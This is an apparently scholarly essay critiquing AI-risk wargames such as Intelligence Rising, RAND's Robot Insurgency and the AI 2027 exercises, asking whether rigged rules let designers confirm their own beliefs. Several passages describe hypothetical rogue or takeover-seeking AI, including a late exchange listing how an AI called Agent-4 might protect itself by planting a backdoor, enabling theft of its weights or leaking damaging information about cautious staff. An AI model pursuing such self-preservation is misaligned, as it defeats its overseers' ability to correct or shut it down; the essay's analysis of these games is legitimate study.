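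The clearest evidence is in the rules. Players of Intelligence Rising work through a tree of technologies that leads to radically transformative AI, the game's most advanced level, whose deployment usually ends the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set progress along this tree "faster than our median estimates" so that players would come to expect faster progress. A median estimate is the date by which a forecaster thinks something is as likely as not to have happened. For example, if the designers' median for a milestone was 2035 and the game usually reached it by 2030, most players would see a timeline that the designers thought less likely than not.

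These designers moved the rules away from their best guess and toward the lesson they wanted players to learn, so they can't say they were only trying to be accurate, as designers who use their best guess can. They are open about the change, and also admit to "pushing narratives".

A faster pace also has innocent advantages. Intelligence Rising's *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, an undated set of slides for players, gives a session four to six rounds. At two years a round, that covers eight to twelve years, so a technology that took twenty years to arrive would never appear. Emergency planners also rehearse for worse conditions than they expect, without being thought deceitful.

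Gruetzemacher and colleagues later remarked that the game's faster pace had proved "surprisingly more accurate" than their own estimates. Players who accepted the game's timeline therefore left with a better forecast than the designers could have given them, so it is hard to say that the setting harmed them. But the designers still chose a faster pace than they expected, much as a weather forecaster who thinks rain is 50% likely and announces 80% misreports the odds even if it rains.

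The comparison with a forecaster is fair only if the designers led players to think the pace was their honest estimate. The slides come close to this. They describe the game's dynamics as "representative of the future of AI tech development" and the game itself as a "sandbox for exploring futures". They explain how players win and lose, including that everyone loses if somebody develops a transformative technology without enough safety, but they don't mention an aim of raising awareness or a deliberately fast pace. A facilitator may well have explained both aloud, and other sessions may have used other slides. But a player who relied on this set would reasonably have taken the pace for the designers' best guess.

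Other descriptions of the game focus more on education. OpenCharities' *Technology Strategy Roleplay* records the charity's formal object as educating the public, and especially "current and future decision makers", about the impact and governance of transformative technologies. The register also lists the charity under "Advocacy/advice/information", but that label is too broad to prove much. According to CSER, the game lets decision-makers "stress-test their assumptions", though the test itself relies on the designers' assumptions.

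After each unstructured game, however, the facilitator revealed any hidden information and asked players to record disagreements with how actions had turned out. Avin and colleagues considered this crucial for challenging the facilitator's biases and gaps in knowledge, and said it would also help participants absorb what they had learned. The same conversation was therefore meant to support both exploration and teaching.

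Daniel Kokotajlo combined advocacy and research even more openly in a 2021 post, *Two AI-risk-related game design ideas*, written before he ran the AI Futures Project. In the first game, players would act as an AI that secretly wants to take over the world. His advocacy aim was to end the idea that people could "always just pull the plug" on a misbehaving AI. His other aims were closer to research. He hoped that players would discover new ways for AI to be dangerous, and perhaps some ways for things to go well, and that watching researchers and policy experts play would show how they expected events to unfold.

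The second idea was a new mode for the computer game StarCraft. A player could build a supercomputer that summoned a more skilled human player, who might or might not be on the summoner's side. Building research centres beforehand would make this player more likely to be loyal. In what he called his "success fantasy", people would take an interest in AI risk and join the community, and the mode would provide a memorable example of rivals cutting corners on safety.

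Kokotajlo then pointed out a flaw in the competitive version. He thought almost any human side winning would be far better than a hostile AI winning, so an accurate game would let every original player win if any of them built an AI on their side. He called that version boring. In his view, the competitive version reflected how many decision-makers think the world works, and he planned to talk about why they were wrong. The rule would therefore have modeled beliefs he considered false, which players could easily miss unless somebody told them.

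### Games with mixed purposes

Avin and others at CSER released a modification of the computer game Civilization V in 2018. Civilization players guide a people from ancient times to the near future. The modification lets them invest in AI research until they build a smarter-than-human AI, while the risk of a rogue AI grows. Avin told MIT Technology Review that the team wanted to "test our understanding of the concepts" in a simulated world and see how players would respond. He also described the project as outreach that would take "serious issues to a wider audience".

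The research purpose is credible because programming an idea requires making it precise. If the rules for AI risk produced nonsense in play, the team would learn that its concepts were muddled. It could also learn whether players spent resources on safety when a rival was catching up. But playing the game could not show that safety research fails to reduce the risk, because the team programmed it to work. The designers could therefore learn about their concepts and about players from the modification, but almost nothing about real AI.

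Avin knew the game might perpetuate fears about AI, but he said that players who notice the danger also discover a "range of tools" for reducing it. That range is narrower than the phrase suggests, since MIT Technology Review describes safety research as the only thing that reduces the risk. People playing at home also have no facilitator to argue with and no discussion afterwards.

The planned successor to The Endgame is still at the idea stage. Its designer, who was new to AI safety, published *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* (2026) to invite objections. The project is meant to produce empirical data, educate the public and be fun, purposes that the designer admits "arguably compete against each other". The educational aim involves advocacy, because the designer is shocked by how many educated people don't grasp how severe the problem is.

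These competing purposes affect the choice of winning conditions. Letting the game run with no winner feels more scientific to the designer, but unsatisfying to play. The alternative is to publish separate winning conditions for each faction, with everyone else losing if the AI meets its own. That would make the game livelier, but it would also give players a reason to sabotage one another while they contain the AI. Anyone who later reported that governments undermine each other in a crisis would need to say that the scoring encouraged it.

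The designer was more careful about geopolitics, reasoning that having only the United States and China "perhaps presupposes conflict between them", so the successor would include several powers whose alliances could change. Yet in the same document the designer calls conflict between states "probably inevitable".

The AI players would begin as little more than spectators. Companies would earn money from each new model, but any model might turn out to be dangerous. As the models improved, the AI faction would gain abilities such as launching cyberattacks, persuading people and taking over military units, and its current strength would probably be secret. At around "Tier 6", it would become "virtually unstoppable" unless the entire world dropped everything to fight it, and even that might not be enough. The designer rejects an evenly matched contest between humanity and the AI as "boring and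 unhelpful as an analog for reality".

This game could still end well, because companies might stop early or governments might unite in time. But its design steers players toward catastrophe, since money pushes companies to continue and secrecy hides how little time is left. If the designer believes that advanced AI would be overwhelming, building that belief into the rules is honest modelling, but the AI's victories then can't count as empirical data, though the alliances that players form along the way might. The designer also wants game masters to be able to change the starting conditions and numbers, so a sceptic could at least ask for a version in which the AI never becomes unstoppable.

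RAND's Robot Insurgency looks more rigid than either of these games but is probably the most exploratory of them. In the first turn, players respond to an unexplained cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, water and power systems that has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Whatever they recommend, they learn a week later in the story that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack and have begun taking over factories around the world. RAND stipulates the rogue AI and presents it as the game's scenario.

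Smith and colleagues wanted to know what officials would struggle to understand in such a crisis, what capabilities they would want and what plans they would need. The scenario leaves many of these questions open. In two of the runs, some participants thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others warned that vigilantes would wreck systems the country needed. Ideas for fighting the AI ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. Smith and colleagues could have been wrong about any of this beforehand, as an exploratory game requires.

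Some of the findings are less surprising. Participants in all four runs asked for better ways to analyse AI and to cooperate with China, as people naturally would after hearing that a rogue AI is spreading worldwide. Their requests are weak evidence about how much a real government should spend on either. Fewer of the players were officials than the setting suggests. Smith and colleagues count 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere among the 50 participants, and only the last run consisted entirely of current and former officials. RAND's plans for further runs are promising because players may be able to trace the attack quickly or have better-protected infrastructure. Those runs would be alternative conditions games in Bartels's sense.

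The choice of scenario still reflects a judgement. Smith and colleagues say the team "chose to lean into" loss of control over AI because people often describe the potential risk as very large, even though it is unclear how it would appear. Officials who spend two hours planning for a rogue AI may come to see such planning as a normal part of government, whether or not RAND wants them to.

RAND funded the work from its own income and from gifts, and the donors it names include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview and Jaan Tallinn. Several of them are leading funders of AI safety, and Tallinn co-founded CSER. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings, and the open questions in the exercise are consistent with that. Still, the funding makes RAND more closely connected to the AI safety field than it first appears.

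### When advocacy is a fault

People often argue for their views in articles and films, and it would be strange to forbid this only in games. The Open Data Institute developed a board game called Datopolis in 2015 and 2016 that, according to Nesta, aims to change how the public thinks about open data. Players have a fair idea of the view it will promote from its subject and the developer's name.

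The designer Frank Lantz, in *How Games Will Save the World (Again)*, goes further and says that games matter by creating new experiences, not "by making arguments and supplying evidence". If he is right, asking whether an AI game is balanced may make as little sense as asking whether a song is. This would defend a designer who only wanted to show players what a crisis feels like, but not one who published policy recommendations afterwards.

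Dougherty's pandemic games provide a better defence. Experts had rehearsed something close to the real disaster, but it made little difference, so he concludes that wargamers need to tell more persuasive stories. Someone who sincerely believes that AI could kill everyone might reasonably feel that they would let players down by making a dull, even-handed game. Fire drills also assume a fire, and we don't expect the organisers to give equal time to the possibility that there won't be one.

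Anyone with a cause can reason this way. David Sacks could commission an equally vivid game in which cautious regulators let China win the AI race, and its players might leave just as shaken. If vivid games persuade people whether or not the rules are sound, people will end up believing whoever hires the best designer. Fire drills avoid this problem because everyone already agrees that fires happen, and because nobody uses the number of drills to estimate how often fires occur.

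Disclosure helps because players can then discount what they have experienced. They need to know which settings differ from the designers' best estimates, and in which direction. A general statement that the designers are worried about AI is not much use. For Intelligence Rising, the sentence "AI advances faster in this game than we expect it to in reality" would have been enough. A designer might object that saying so would weaken the lesson, but the designer is relying on players' ignorance if the lesson works only when they don't know how the rules were adjusted.

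A more sympathetic objection is that too much explanation at the start spoils a game. The discussion afterwards is a natural place to explain the designers' assumptions, and Avin and colleagues already used theirs to reveal hidden information. But this may be a little late, since players will have spent hours acting on those assumptions. Experienced AI researchers will often spot an aggressive timeline without help, but newcomers can't. Bartels warns that open role-play may suit less experienced audiences poorly and generally needs correction afterwards.

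British charity regulators expect educational work to be balanced, so a group can be open about its opinions and still not meet their standard for education. The Charity Commission's *Regulatory alert issued to charitable think tanks* contrasts educational work, which explores both sides and a range of options, with selective information "in support of a preconceived point of view". In *The Global Warming Policy Foundation*, its report on a group that campaigned on climate policy, the Commission found that the group's publications and website, taken as a whole, promoted a particular position. It held that education on controversial subjects requires balance, with enough weight given to competing arguments. Scotland's regulator, OSCR, reached a similar initial view of an organisation that wanted to draft a Scottish constitution. OSCR's *The advancement of education* explains that some of the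 organisation's activities aimed to persuade people of a viewpoint.

Intelligence Rising belongs to an educational charity, so the standard is directly relevant to it. The game's technology tree was set to shift players' expectations, which counts against it, but players can cooperate, and the early sessions invited them to dispute the facilitator's rulings. If a regulator judges the charity's work as a whole, the technology tree setting alone seems unlikely to outweigh everything else. One weakness of the standard is that requiring balance can make a poorly supported view look more credible than it is. This is less of a concern for AI catastrophe than for climate change, because experts on AI disagree so widely.

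Any standard for games built by safety organisations should also apply to games built by others. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre made the Scenario Exploration System to engage EU policy-makers with possible futures. Bontoux, Sweeney and colleagues (2019) say it gets participants thinking systematically about the long term in less than three hours. This aim is exploratory, but a public body that chooses the scenarios still influences which futures its officials will think about.

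Commercial interests can be easier to spot. *No Man's Land* is a role-playing game about AI and defence technology from the venture capital firm Lux Capital. One character is the chief executive of a company called DarkLark, who went to the West Coast to work on old defence problems that "legacy government contractors" had left unaddressed. This criticism of established contractors is part of the story before play begins, and Lux, which invests in young technology companies, has good reason to want people to believe it.

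Military sponsors have budgets and favourite weapons to defend. Bartels sensibly advises designers to work as closely as possible with sponsors to understand what they hope to learn, but a sponsor can also use that contact to signal the result it wants, such as a finding that an expensive ship is worth buying. Safety organisations usually have nothing to sell, and their designers often waive their fees, but they have a cause to advance. Someone who believes that everyone's survival depends on persuading officials may be more tempted to bias a game than someone with a contract to win.

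## How the rules of Intelligence Rising lead to racing and catastrophe

Intelligence Rising is a good case for checking whether advocacy has distorted a game's rules, because its designers have published many of the rules and a long account of what happened in play. Their table of recurring patterns lists the rules most closely connected to each one. A critic can then ask how much the players contributed to each pattern.

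### A full turn

A session usually has four teams of two or three people. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and the other two play companies, typically Google's parent company Alphabet and the Chinese firm Tencent. Each team has scores for hard power (military strength), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget, and a number of AI researchers, called talent. All teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

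A round takes about half an hour and covers two years. Teams negotiate, and then each commits to two policy actions without knowing what the others have chosen, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain. An action can be almost anything players can describe, such as a new law, a bribe or a naval blockade. Under the rules in Intelligence Rising's player slides, at least one of the two actions must be public. A team can give the other to the facilitator in secret and can also hide its research.

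Every team also assigns its researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart of which inventions make others possible. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that handles language and models the world, and one for AI that learns by acting in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level leads to radically transformative AI, which in the game means either AGI, which acts as a single agent with goals, or "comprehensive AI services", a collection of narrower systems that together can do as much.

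Suppose the Alphabet team has four units of talent. It publicly opens a research hub in Africa to attract more, and secretly uses its cyber power to find out what Tencent is doing. It puts three units into the next language technology and one into safety research. In the 2020 version that Avin and colleagues described, each unit gives the team one die, and in the slides a 5 or 6 counts as a success. If one success is enough, the language project has a 70% chance of succeeding and the safety project 33%. The facilitator then resolves every team's moves together and narrates the next two years.

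A success usually makes the next one easier. In the slides' examples, a general language model adds a unit of talent, a product based on it adds a point of budget, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. New AI can also create "concerns", harmful side effects that lower global stability unless players deal with them. Every second round, a dice roll that accounts for recent events decides the American election.

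A team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full round, or if it safely develops AGI or comprehensive AI services. Everybody loses if global stability reaches zero, or if anyone develops either technology without enough safety.

According to CSER, the designers did not add victory conditions and concerns until after the first structured version. They did so partly to keep the game focused on its main objectives and partly to make sessions easier to evaluate. One of those objectives is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible", so the additions probably also had a persuasive purpose.

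### What the facilitators recorded

Gruetzemacher and colleagues released their study of the game as a preprint in October 2024 and published it in the journal *Futures* in 2025. It covers 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. Shahar Avin facilitated 20 of the games, James Fox 19 and Ross Gruetzemacher 15, with some overlap. All three had helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. The fourth author, Alexander Saeri, had not facilitated any of the games and led the collection of the others' views.

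Facilitators were supposed to fill in a form after each game, recounting the main events and ranking eleven themes such as espionage, military threats and agreements. They did so for 17 games (40%). They had also written a report for the client for about a quarter of the games. Saeri gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each then answered three questions independently, and the three of them sorted the answers into groups on a virtual whiteboard.

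This is a sensible way to collect experts' impressions, but it can't produce reliable frequencies. Twenty-six games had no form, so phrases such as "in most games" rest partly on memory, and people who expect races probably remember races better. The study also has no tally of good and bad endings, so readers can't use it to work out how often the game ends in catastrophe.

The audience was also sympathetic. The five games at effective altruism conferences had 20 to 60 players each, compared with 4 to 20 elsewhere, so they account for a larger share of players than of games.

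The summary on the journal's website is less careful than the article. In its list of highlights, Gruetzemacher and colleagues state that developing advanced AI "typically leads to AI races between states" or companies, but they do not mention a game in any of the highlights.

### Stipulated, steered and emergent results

The result in Take Back Illinois was stipulated, because the rules guaranteed it. The failure of the invented treaty, which held 8% of the time, was steered, because the dice made it likely but not certain. An emergent result comes from players' choices, and the rules neither guarantee nor favour it. For example, if a game has no rule about religion and players keep founding churches that worship the AI, the churches are emergent.

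Emergent results aren't necessarily true of the world, since players bring their own prejudices to the game. The boundaries between categories are also not sharp, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not sort their findings this way. The classification below relies mostly on the rules they list beside each pattern.

| Finding | Rules or rulings behind it | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies outrun governments | The designers set companies to race ahead unless governments act early | Close to stipulated |
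| Survival depends on a dice roll | The facilitator rolls for safety at the end, usually even after a successful treaty | Close to stipulated |
| Companies race to build the most advanced AI | Victory conditions, research that brings in more talent, a last turn | Steered |
| The side in second place attacks the leader | Victory conditions, and powers that teams can use for attacks | Steered |
| Treaties break down | An optional check in which each party can secretly defect | Steered |
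| Elections disrupt American policy | A dice roll for the presidency every two rounds | Steered |
| No team delays deployment over imminent safety concerns | The facilitator offers the choice, but victory conditions and the last turn discourage it | Steered, with an emergent part |
| Chinese government players and Tencent act as one | They have separate teams and no instruction to combine | Mostly emergent |
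| Chinese government players take safety seriously | None listed | Mostly emergent |

### Why companies outrun governments

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that "companies will race ahead" and create problems for states, unless governments act early on regulation or foresight. They report that companies outpaced governments in most games. The rules come close to stipulating this result. A government team could in principle prevent it, but has few chances to. The American government gets two policy actions a round, or ten over the ten years of a five-round game. It uses some of these to win elections or compete with China, while both companies can bring out new technology every round.

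Government players in these games also had no list of policies to choose from, whereas companies could choose their projects from the technology tree. Facilitators saw government players struggle to invent useful regulation, and some were still working on misinformation and data governance when companies were pursuing radically transformative AI. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' example, global stability falls from 7 to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn, mainly because nobody has dealt with the concerns.

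They take the players' lack of ideas as a reason for governments to consult outside experts early. That may be good advice, but the performance of a player who has been president for twenty minutes is weak evidence of how quickly a real administration would come up with ideas.

The designers had historical grounds for expecting governments to lag. They point out that car regulation took roughly a century to bring deaths down to a low level, and that social media went unregulated for more than a decade. Those cases are evidence about regulators that doesn't depend on anyone having played the game.

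### Why players race

Under the victory conditions in the slides, a team does not win by spending the whole game making AI safer and leaving the world peaceful and prosperous, though a real government would be delighted with that outcome. A team also does not win when someone else succeeds, so if Alphabet safely builds AGI, only Alphabet wins. Kokotajlo noticed the same problem in his StarCraft idea.

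Gruetzemacher and colleagues call the game implicitly zero-sum, meaning that one team's gain is another's loss. The teams have no way to win together, but they do share an interest in safety because all four can lose together.

Players have even more reason to race at the end of the session. Suppose Alphabet could deploy a system now with a 60% chance that it is safe, or spend another round on safety and raise the chance to 90%. If Alphabet sees a 20% risk that a rival will win or ruin everything in the meantime, waiting gives it a 72% chance of victory, compared with 60% for deploying now. In the last round, a team that waits can't win this way because it has no later chance to deploy, so deploying is the better choice at 60% and would be even at 10%. The choice changes only because the session is ending, since the technology and the team's goals are the same. A real company that delays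 a system can still release it later.

The last turn weakens treaties for a similar reason. Countries often keep promises because they fear retaliation, and nobody can retaliate after the game ends. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races often led to negotiations near the end, but that these usually failed to satisfy both states. Even when players hastily drafted an agreement, somebody often defected, and conflict followed in the closing minutes.

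Players do not always know which round will be the last, because the slides announce four to six rounds. If the facilitator picked the number at random, a team in round four would have a two-in-three chance of another round, and a team in round five would have an even chance. But players who have set aside an afternoon can usually tell when time is running out. One player's simplified adaptation, *agi development role playing game*, always ends after the fifth round. It also makes declaring a winner optional, which should reduce the temptation to gamble at the end.

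Early free-form sessions typically continued until radically transformative AI emerged, according to CSER. That made them unlikely to end with the world deciding not to build the technology.

Victory conditions can't fully explain the racing, because players behaved in much the same way before the game formally had any. In 2020, Avin and colleagues wrote that players in almost all the games kept pursuing more advanced technology with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved destabilising or risky. However, the team had played only a small number of games with its new structured system, and the technology tree already gave players a series of advances to work through.

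Players may have arrived expecting a race, or they may have enjoyed unlocking things, as people do in many games with technology trees. The slides also encourage racing by requiring teams to assign all their talent every turn, so a team can't slow down just by leaving its researchers idle. The wording of this rule mentions only new technologies, capabilities and products, although the tree also includes safety research.

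### The safety roll

When a team deploys radically transformative AI, the facilitator rolls dice to determine whether it is safe. Several teams often deploy it on the final turn. The facilitator then rolls separately for each team, and a single failure gives everyone a bad ending. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't publish the odds, and they say facilitators varied somewhat in how they judged a system's safety. As an illustration, if each team's system had an 80% chance of being safe, the chance of a good ending would be 80% with one team, 64% with two, 51% with three and 41% with four.

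Racing would therefore be dangerous in this game even if it made no team less careful. If four teams were each as careful as a lone team, the game would still end badly more often than not, because any one of them could fail. Each would need to be about 95% safe to bring the chance of a good ending back to 80%. An agreement that let only one team deploy would almost double the chance of a good ending without any extra safety research. Facilitators found that cooperation led to better outcomes, and this arithmetic explains part of the benefit.

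In practice, according to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, companies racing to build radically transformative AI either ignored safety until the very end or tried to get governments to share its cost. They would presumably have had a better chance of passing the roll with more time, and having several teams roll increased the risk further.

Separate rolls make sense only if the companies' failures are largely independent. If all the companies used the same safety methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together. If their outcomes were perfectly correlated, the chance of a good ending would be 80% however many teams deployed. The rule also assumes that three safe systems could not contain one unsafe system. Both assumptions are defensible, but an optimist about AI would dispute them, and players could easily miss them.

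Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that in nearly all the races they observed, humanity's survival came down to a roll of the dice, "something that we should all find unacceptable". The game's designers chose to include that roll, and it typically still decides the ending even when all parties keep a treaty and wait until they can verify safety with very high confidence. The dice represent real doubts about whether safety methods will work and whether countries can govern the result, but players can't learn how large those doubts should be from any number of games.

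### Attacks, secrets and broken treaties

In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from completing radically transformative AI. The victory conditions encourage this. If China has a cyber power of 8 and the next highest score is 5, China will win after one more round unless somebody closes the gap, and sabotage is an obvious way to do it. A public-spirited team also has a reason to attack, because everyone loses if a careless rival deploys an unsafe system.

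After watching such attacks, the facilitators became much more worried that a real AI race could lead to war. They may be right, but players could gain by attacking under these rules, so the attacks are weak grounds for a large change in their views.

Most teams also used underhand tactics in private while criticising others for them in public. In one example from the study, Microsoft signs a treaty against advancing AI before the safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. Real companies keep secrets too, but they employ thousands of people who might talk. A team of two or three players can hide a forbidden project by telling only the facilitator, although rivals may still discover it through espionage.

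Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly, and in those few, defections were common. Facilitators could run a defection check, privately asking each party whether it would comply or try to cheat. Usually at least one party with significant AI resources tried to cheat, though this was harder if the players had put effort into verification.

A few cheats can produce that pattern even if most teams act in good faith. If each of four teams is 80% likely to comply, at least one will cheat 59% of the time. The private question may also suggest cheating to players who hadn't considered it. But a game without such a check would assume that countries keep their promises, which many critics would find harder to believe.

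### Elections and the Chinese advantage

Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions were "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States" and that this was "exactly what we're seeing right now". In the game, the United States holds a presidential election every two rounds, and the study lists no comparable source of upheaval in China, so some sensitivity to American politics is inevitable.

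The remaining causes of catastrophe came from the players. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that a switch from a Democratic to a Republican president tended to end badly for the world because the new president abandoned earlier agreements. This result depends on how players imagine a Republican president, and the facilitators noticed that even American players were not good at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one of the other.

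China also benefited from the facilitators' rulings on nationalisation. When the American government tried to take over an AI company, the facilitators might require extra rolls to represent opposition in Congress or legal challenges from the company. Chinese companies were easier to nationalise. The facilitators observed that China was generally more successful at organising its own development of safe AI, largely for this reason. This advantage partly results from the facilitators' rulings, though a specialist in Chinese politics might agree with them.

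Other findings about China came more from the players. The Chinese government team and Tencent spent most of their turns planning at the same table, although the facilitator had presented them as separate teams and had not told them to combine. Chinese government players also assigned researchers to safety, or asked Tencent to, and approached American companies about safety. Facilitators found them at least as diligent about safety as their American counterparts. Someone writing propaganda about the AI race would be unlikely to plan for China to act responsibly.

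However, most players came from Europe and North America, so their caution shows how educated Westerners picture the Chinese government, or perhaps how people who care about AI safety behave in any role. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that many players were less comfortable playing Chinese actors than Western ones, and even confident players may have portrayed their roles inaccurately.

### The choice that no team made

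No team in the 43 games chose to delay deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. This finding is much harder to attribute to the rules. Facilitators explicitly offered the deploying team the option to delay in almost all games. Many of the players knew about AI safety beforehand, and some had spent the session telling governments how much it mattered.

This is a strong pattern. If 40 teams had faced the choice independently and none had delayed, we could be fairly confident that no more than about 7% of similar teams would delay. Poor memory is also less of a concern here than with the other findings, because a facilitator would probably remember a lone exception.

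But teams often faced this choice when the last-turn effect was strongest. Suppose two rivals are already deploying, each with an 80% chance of safety, and a third team is deciding whether to join them. If it does, the world's chance of a good ending falls from 64% to 51%, but the team's own chance of winning rises from zero to 51%. Deploying therefore makes sense for a player who wants to win, but not for one who mainly wants the imaginary world to survive.

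Curiosity probably mattered too. The players had spent hours building toward this technology, and a team that refused to deploy would never learn whether its system was safe. Nobody would actually die if the roll went badly. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't report the odds that teams faced. A team whose system had a 90% chance of being safe could reasonably have thought it better to deploy first than to let a careless rival do so.

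The finding is therefore best described as steered, with an emergent part of unknown size. It is good evidence that people who understand the danger will take the risk in a game scored like this one. It is much weaker evidence about a company's board, which would have different incentives and could meet again the following week. I would still not dismiss it, because at least some of these players had professional reasons to refuse and the facilitator had given them an easy chance to do so.

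### Games that ended well

Teams sometimes paused together before anyone reached AGI or comprehensive AI services. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, this frequently led to a better outcome because it left time to verify safety. Sharing research, working jointly on safety and agreeing on common regulation also helped. In almost every game, at least one team became a champion of safety, sometimes halfway through. The facilitators acknowledge that some of these teams were expressing their players' own opinions or cynically collecting soft power.

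Avin and colleagues saw something similar in the earlier version. Players reached agreements more easily when they started cooperating early or recognised a common threat, such as a dangerous technology nearing completion. They sometimes excused earlier espionage and sabotage once they saw they needed one another. Some alliances also proved stable.

These games show that the rules don't make catastrophe inevitable, but the rules may still favor the designers' view, because a good ending that depends on cooperation supports that view just as well as a bad ending that follows a race. In an outcome that supported David Sacks's view, the leading American company could use its lead to make its AI safe, for example, or a treaty could give the advantage to a careless state. Neither outcome is among the study's twelve groups of recurring patterns.

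The facilitators' opinions can also affect the outcome, because facilitators decide how the rest of the world reacts when players pause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, who are facilitators themselves, describe pauses as "perhaps less realistic". A facilitator can also announce that somebody outside the four teams has made a breakthrough, so the technology may advance even if every team stops.

Running the games changed some of the facilitators' views, which counts in favour of the game as an exploration. They became more willing to accept China winning an AI race, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They also came to see such agreements, in which each side promises to let the other's system of government survive, as often necessary for a good outcome. Neither is a conclusion that researchers in Britain and America would obviously have planned. But the facilitators'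 new attitude to China rests partly on how cautiously Western players portrayed China, and perhaps on the rulings that made Chinese companies easier to control.

### What the designers admit and what they changed

Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge many of these problems. They write that the facilitators, who also helped design the game, push narratives "in particular directions", explicitly and implicitly. Facilitators recruited new colleagues through their professional networks, and the three in the study are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation. They regularly exchanged lessons, so their impressions are not independent. The players tended to be young, educated and affluent.

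The designers were also more open with players about the sped-up technology tree than their slides suggest. Avin and colleagues say they stressed the assumption of fast progress in every debrief, though players heard this only after the game.

Most of these admissions are about people, but recruiting different people would solve only part of the problem. A more varied group of facilitators using the same rules would still roll separately for each deploying team and hold an American election every two rounds.

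The study does discuss some of the game's limits. The game concentrates on large companies, although start-ups were producing many of the most innovative AI systems, and it leaves most of the world without a team. The designers defend the small cast by pointing to early free-form games, where they tried adding actors that could neither build advanced AI nor directly govern it. They found that these actors had few available actions and rarely affected the outcome much. That is a reasonable test, but the facilitator decided how much those actors could achieve. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other groups to develop and run their own AI games so that everyone can compare the results.

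Some of that is starting to happen, although the original designers are still involved. In an essay that The Living Library reposted, Google DeepMind describes designing a game about AI and science that builds on the example of Intelligence Rising. The charity that owns Intelligence Rising was also due to help present a role-play called Science 2030 in London in June 2026, according to SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026).

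The team also added a way to model computing power to Intelligence Rising, at a participant's request, and in 2023 introduced a policy tree based on recent research into governing the most advanced AI. Having to devise policies from scratch had made governments slow and unimaginative, and the tree could help if it gives them a set of policies to work from. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left games with the policy tree out of their analysis, so their study can't show whether governments kept up with the companies any better once they had it.

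## Whether a game's outcome can support its designers' beliefs

When players race in a game whose rules reward racing, a critic can say that the designers have only got back what they put in. In steps, the argument is:

1. The designers believe that competition to build advanced AI leads to disaster.
2. They write rules that express this belief.
3. The game's outcomes follow from the rules.
4. The designers, or people reporting on their work, cite the outcomes in support of the belief.
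5. The outcomes therefore add no support.

The objection is that using a game's outcome to support its designers' beliefs is circular, because the designers built those beliefs into the game. The belief that competition leads to disaster could still be true, even if designers had rigged every game about it. The objection is only that the games give people who don't already hold this belief no reason to adopt it.

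### How well the premises hold

The designers' belief is easy to document, though its strength varies. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, goes further than the game designers do. It calls the scenario's race ending "the only realistic path presented" and finds many "wildly optimistic miracles" in the ending where people slow down. Gruetzemacher and colleagues, by contrast, write that running Intelligence Rising left them swinging between pessimism and optimism.

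Some of the rules clearly express the belief, such as the one that lets companies get ahead of governments. Others have practical origins. The fast pace of technology in Intelligence Rising was meant to shift players' expectations, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that it also kept the geopolitics familiar, since less could change in ten years than in forty. A critic can fairly reply that a rule that favours racing does so whether the designer was making a point or saving time.

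The claim that outcomes follow from the rules is the weakest of the premises, because players do surprise the facilitators. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found it surprisingly common, late in the game, for one side to lead in cyber power while the other led in AI research. They also noticed that building up armies destabilised the world less than building up cyber power. They suggest this is because teams build armies in public and cyber power in private, so even this surprise may come partly from the rule on secret actions. A surprise about cyber power also gives little support to the belief about racing. The critic's argument requires only that the races follow from the rules, and the rules do steer players toward racing.

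### How people have cited the results

Much of what Gruetzemacher and colleagues want to tell policymakers doesn't depend on the game. For example, they base their claim that a few companies hold most of the power over AI on the cost of computing and how talented researchers gathered at DeepMind. The charge of circularity doesn't apply to that claim, but it does apply to their statement that facilitating the game made them more worried about war, and to Gruetzemacher's comment to Axios that he would like to help the Trump administration "realize that there has to be some sort of coordination".

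Players often refused to believe that a single company could grow rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues discuss this under common misconceptions. They grant that the players may have judged the market realistically, but suggest that they may also have struggled to imagine an extreme case, and cite the East India Company as a precedent. They may be right. But the results cannot count against the designers' beliefs if play that matches their expectations is treated as an insight and play that contradicts them as a possible misconception.

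In *AI 2027*, the best-known work to draw on such games, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) cite wargames as one basis for their scenario, along with trends, expert feedback, experience at OpenAI and earlier successful forecasts. They report about 25 tabletop exercises. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending and added the hopeful branch after finishing the first one. This is a modest use of the games, because the scenario has other support.

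One of the scenario's co-authors relied more heavily on the wargames as evidence in an online exchange about the slowdown ending, in which people rein in a hostile AI called Agent-4. A reader asked why Agent-4 wouldn't protect itself first by planting a backdoor in the company's network, letting a competitor steal its weights, or leaking damaging information about the staff who favoured caution. The co-author replied that none of this had happened in their wargames, though perhaps their players had lacked imagination. The co-author also agreed that the strategies were plausible and called the objection the best so far.

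That answer was candid, but the wargames contribute very little to it. If each session had a 5% chance of producing a particular strategy, there would be a 28% chance that none of 25 sessions produced it. A superhuman AI would presumably also think of things that a person playing for one afternoon would not.

The later sessions are even less useful for checking the scenario. They begin within the AI 2027 story, so players who finish it in a similar way haven't independently confirmed the scenario.

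### How far one game should move a belief

The outcomes of most of these games can add some support for their designers' beliefs. How much a game that ends in a race supports the belief that the real world is prone to racing depends on how much more often the game would end that way if the belief were true than if it were false.

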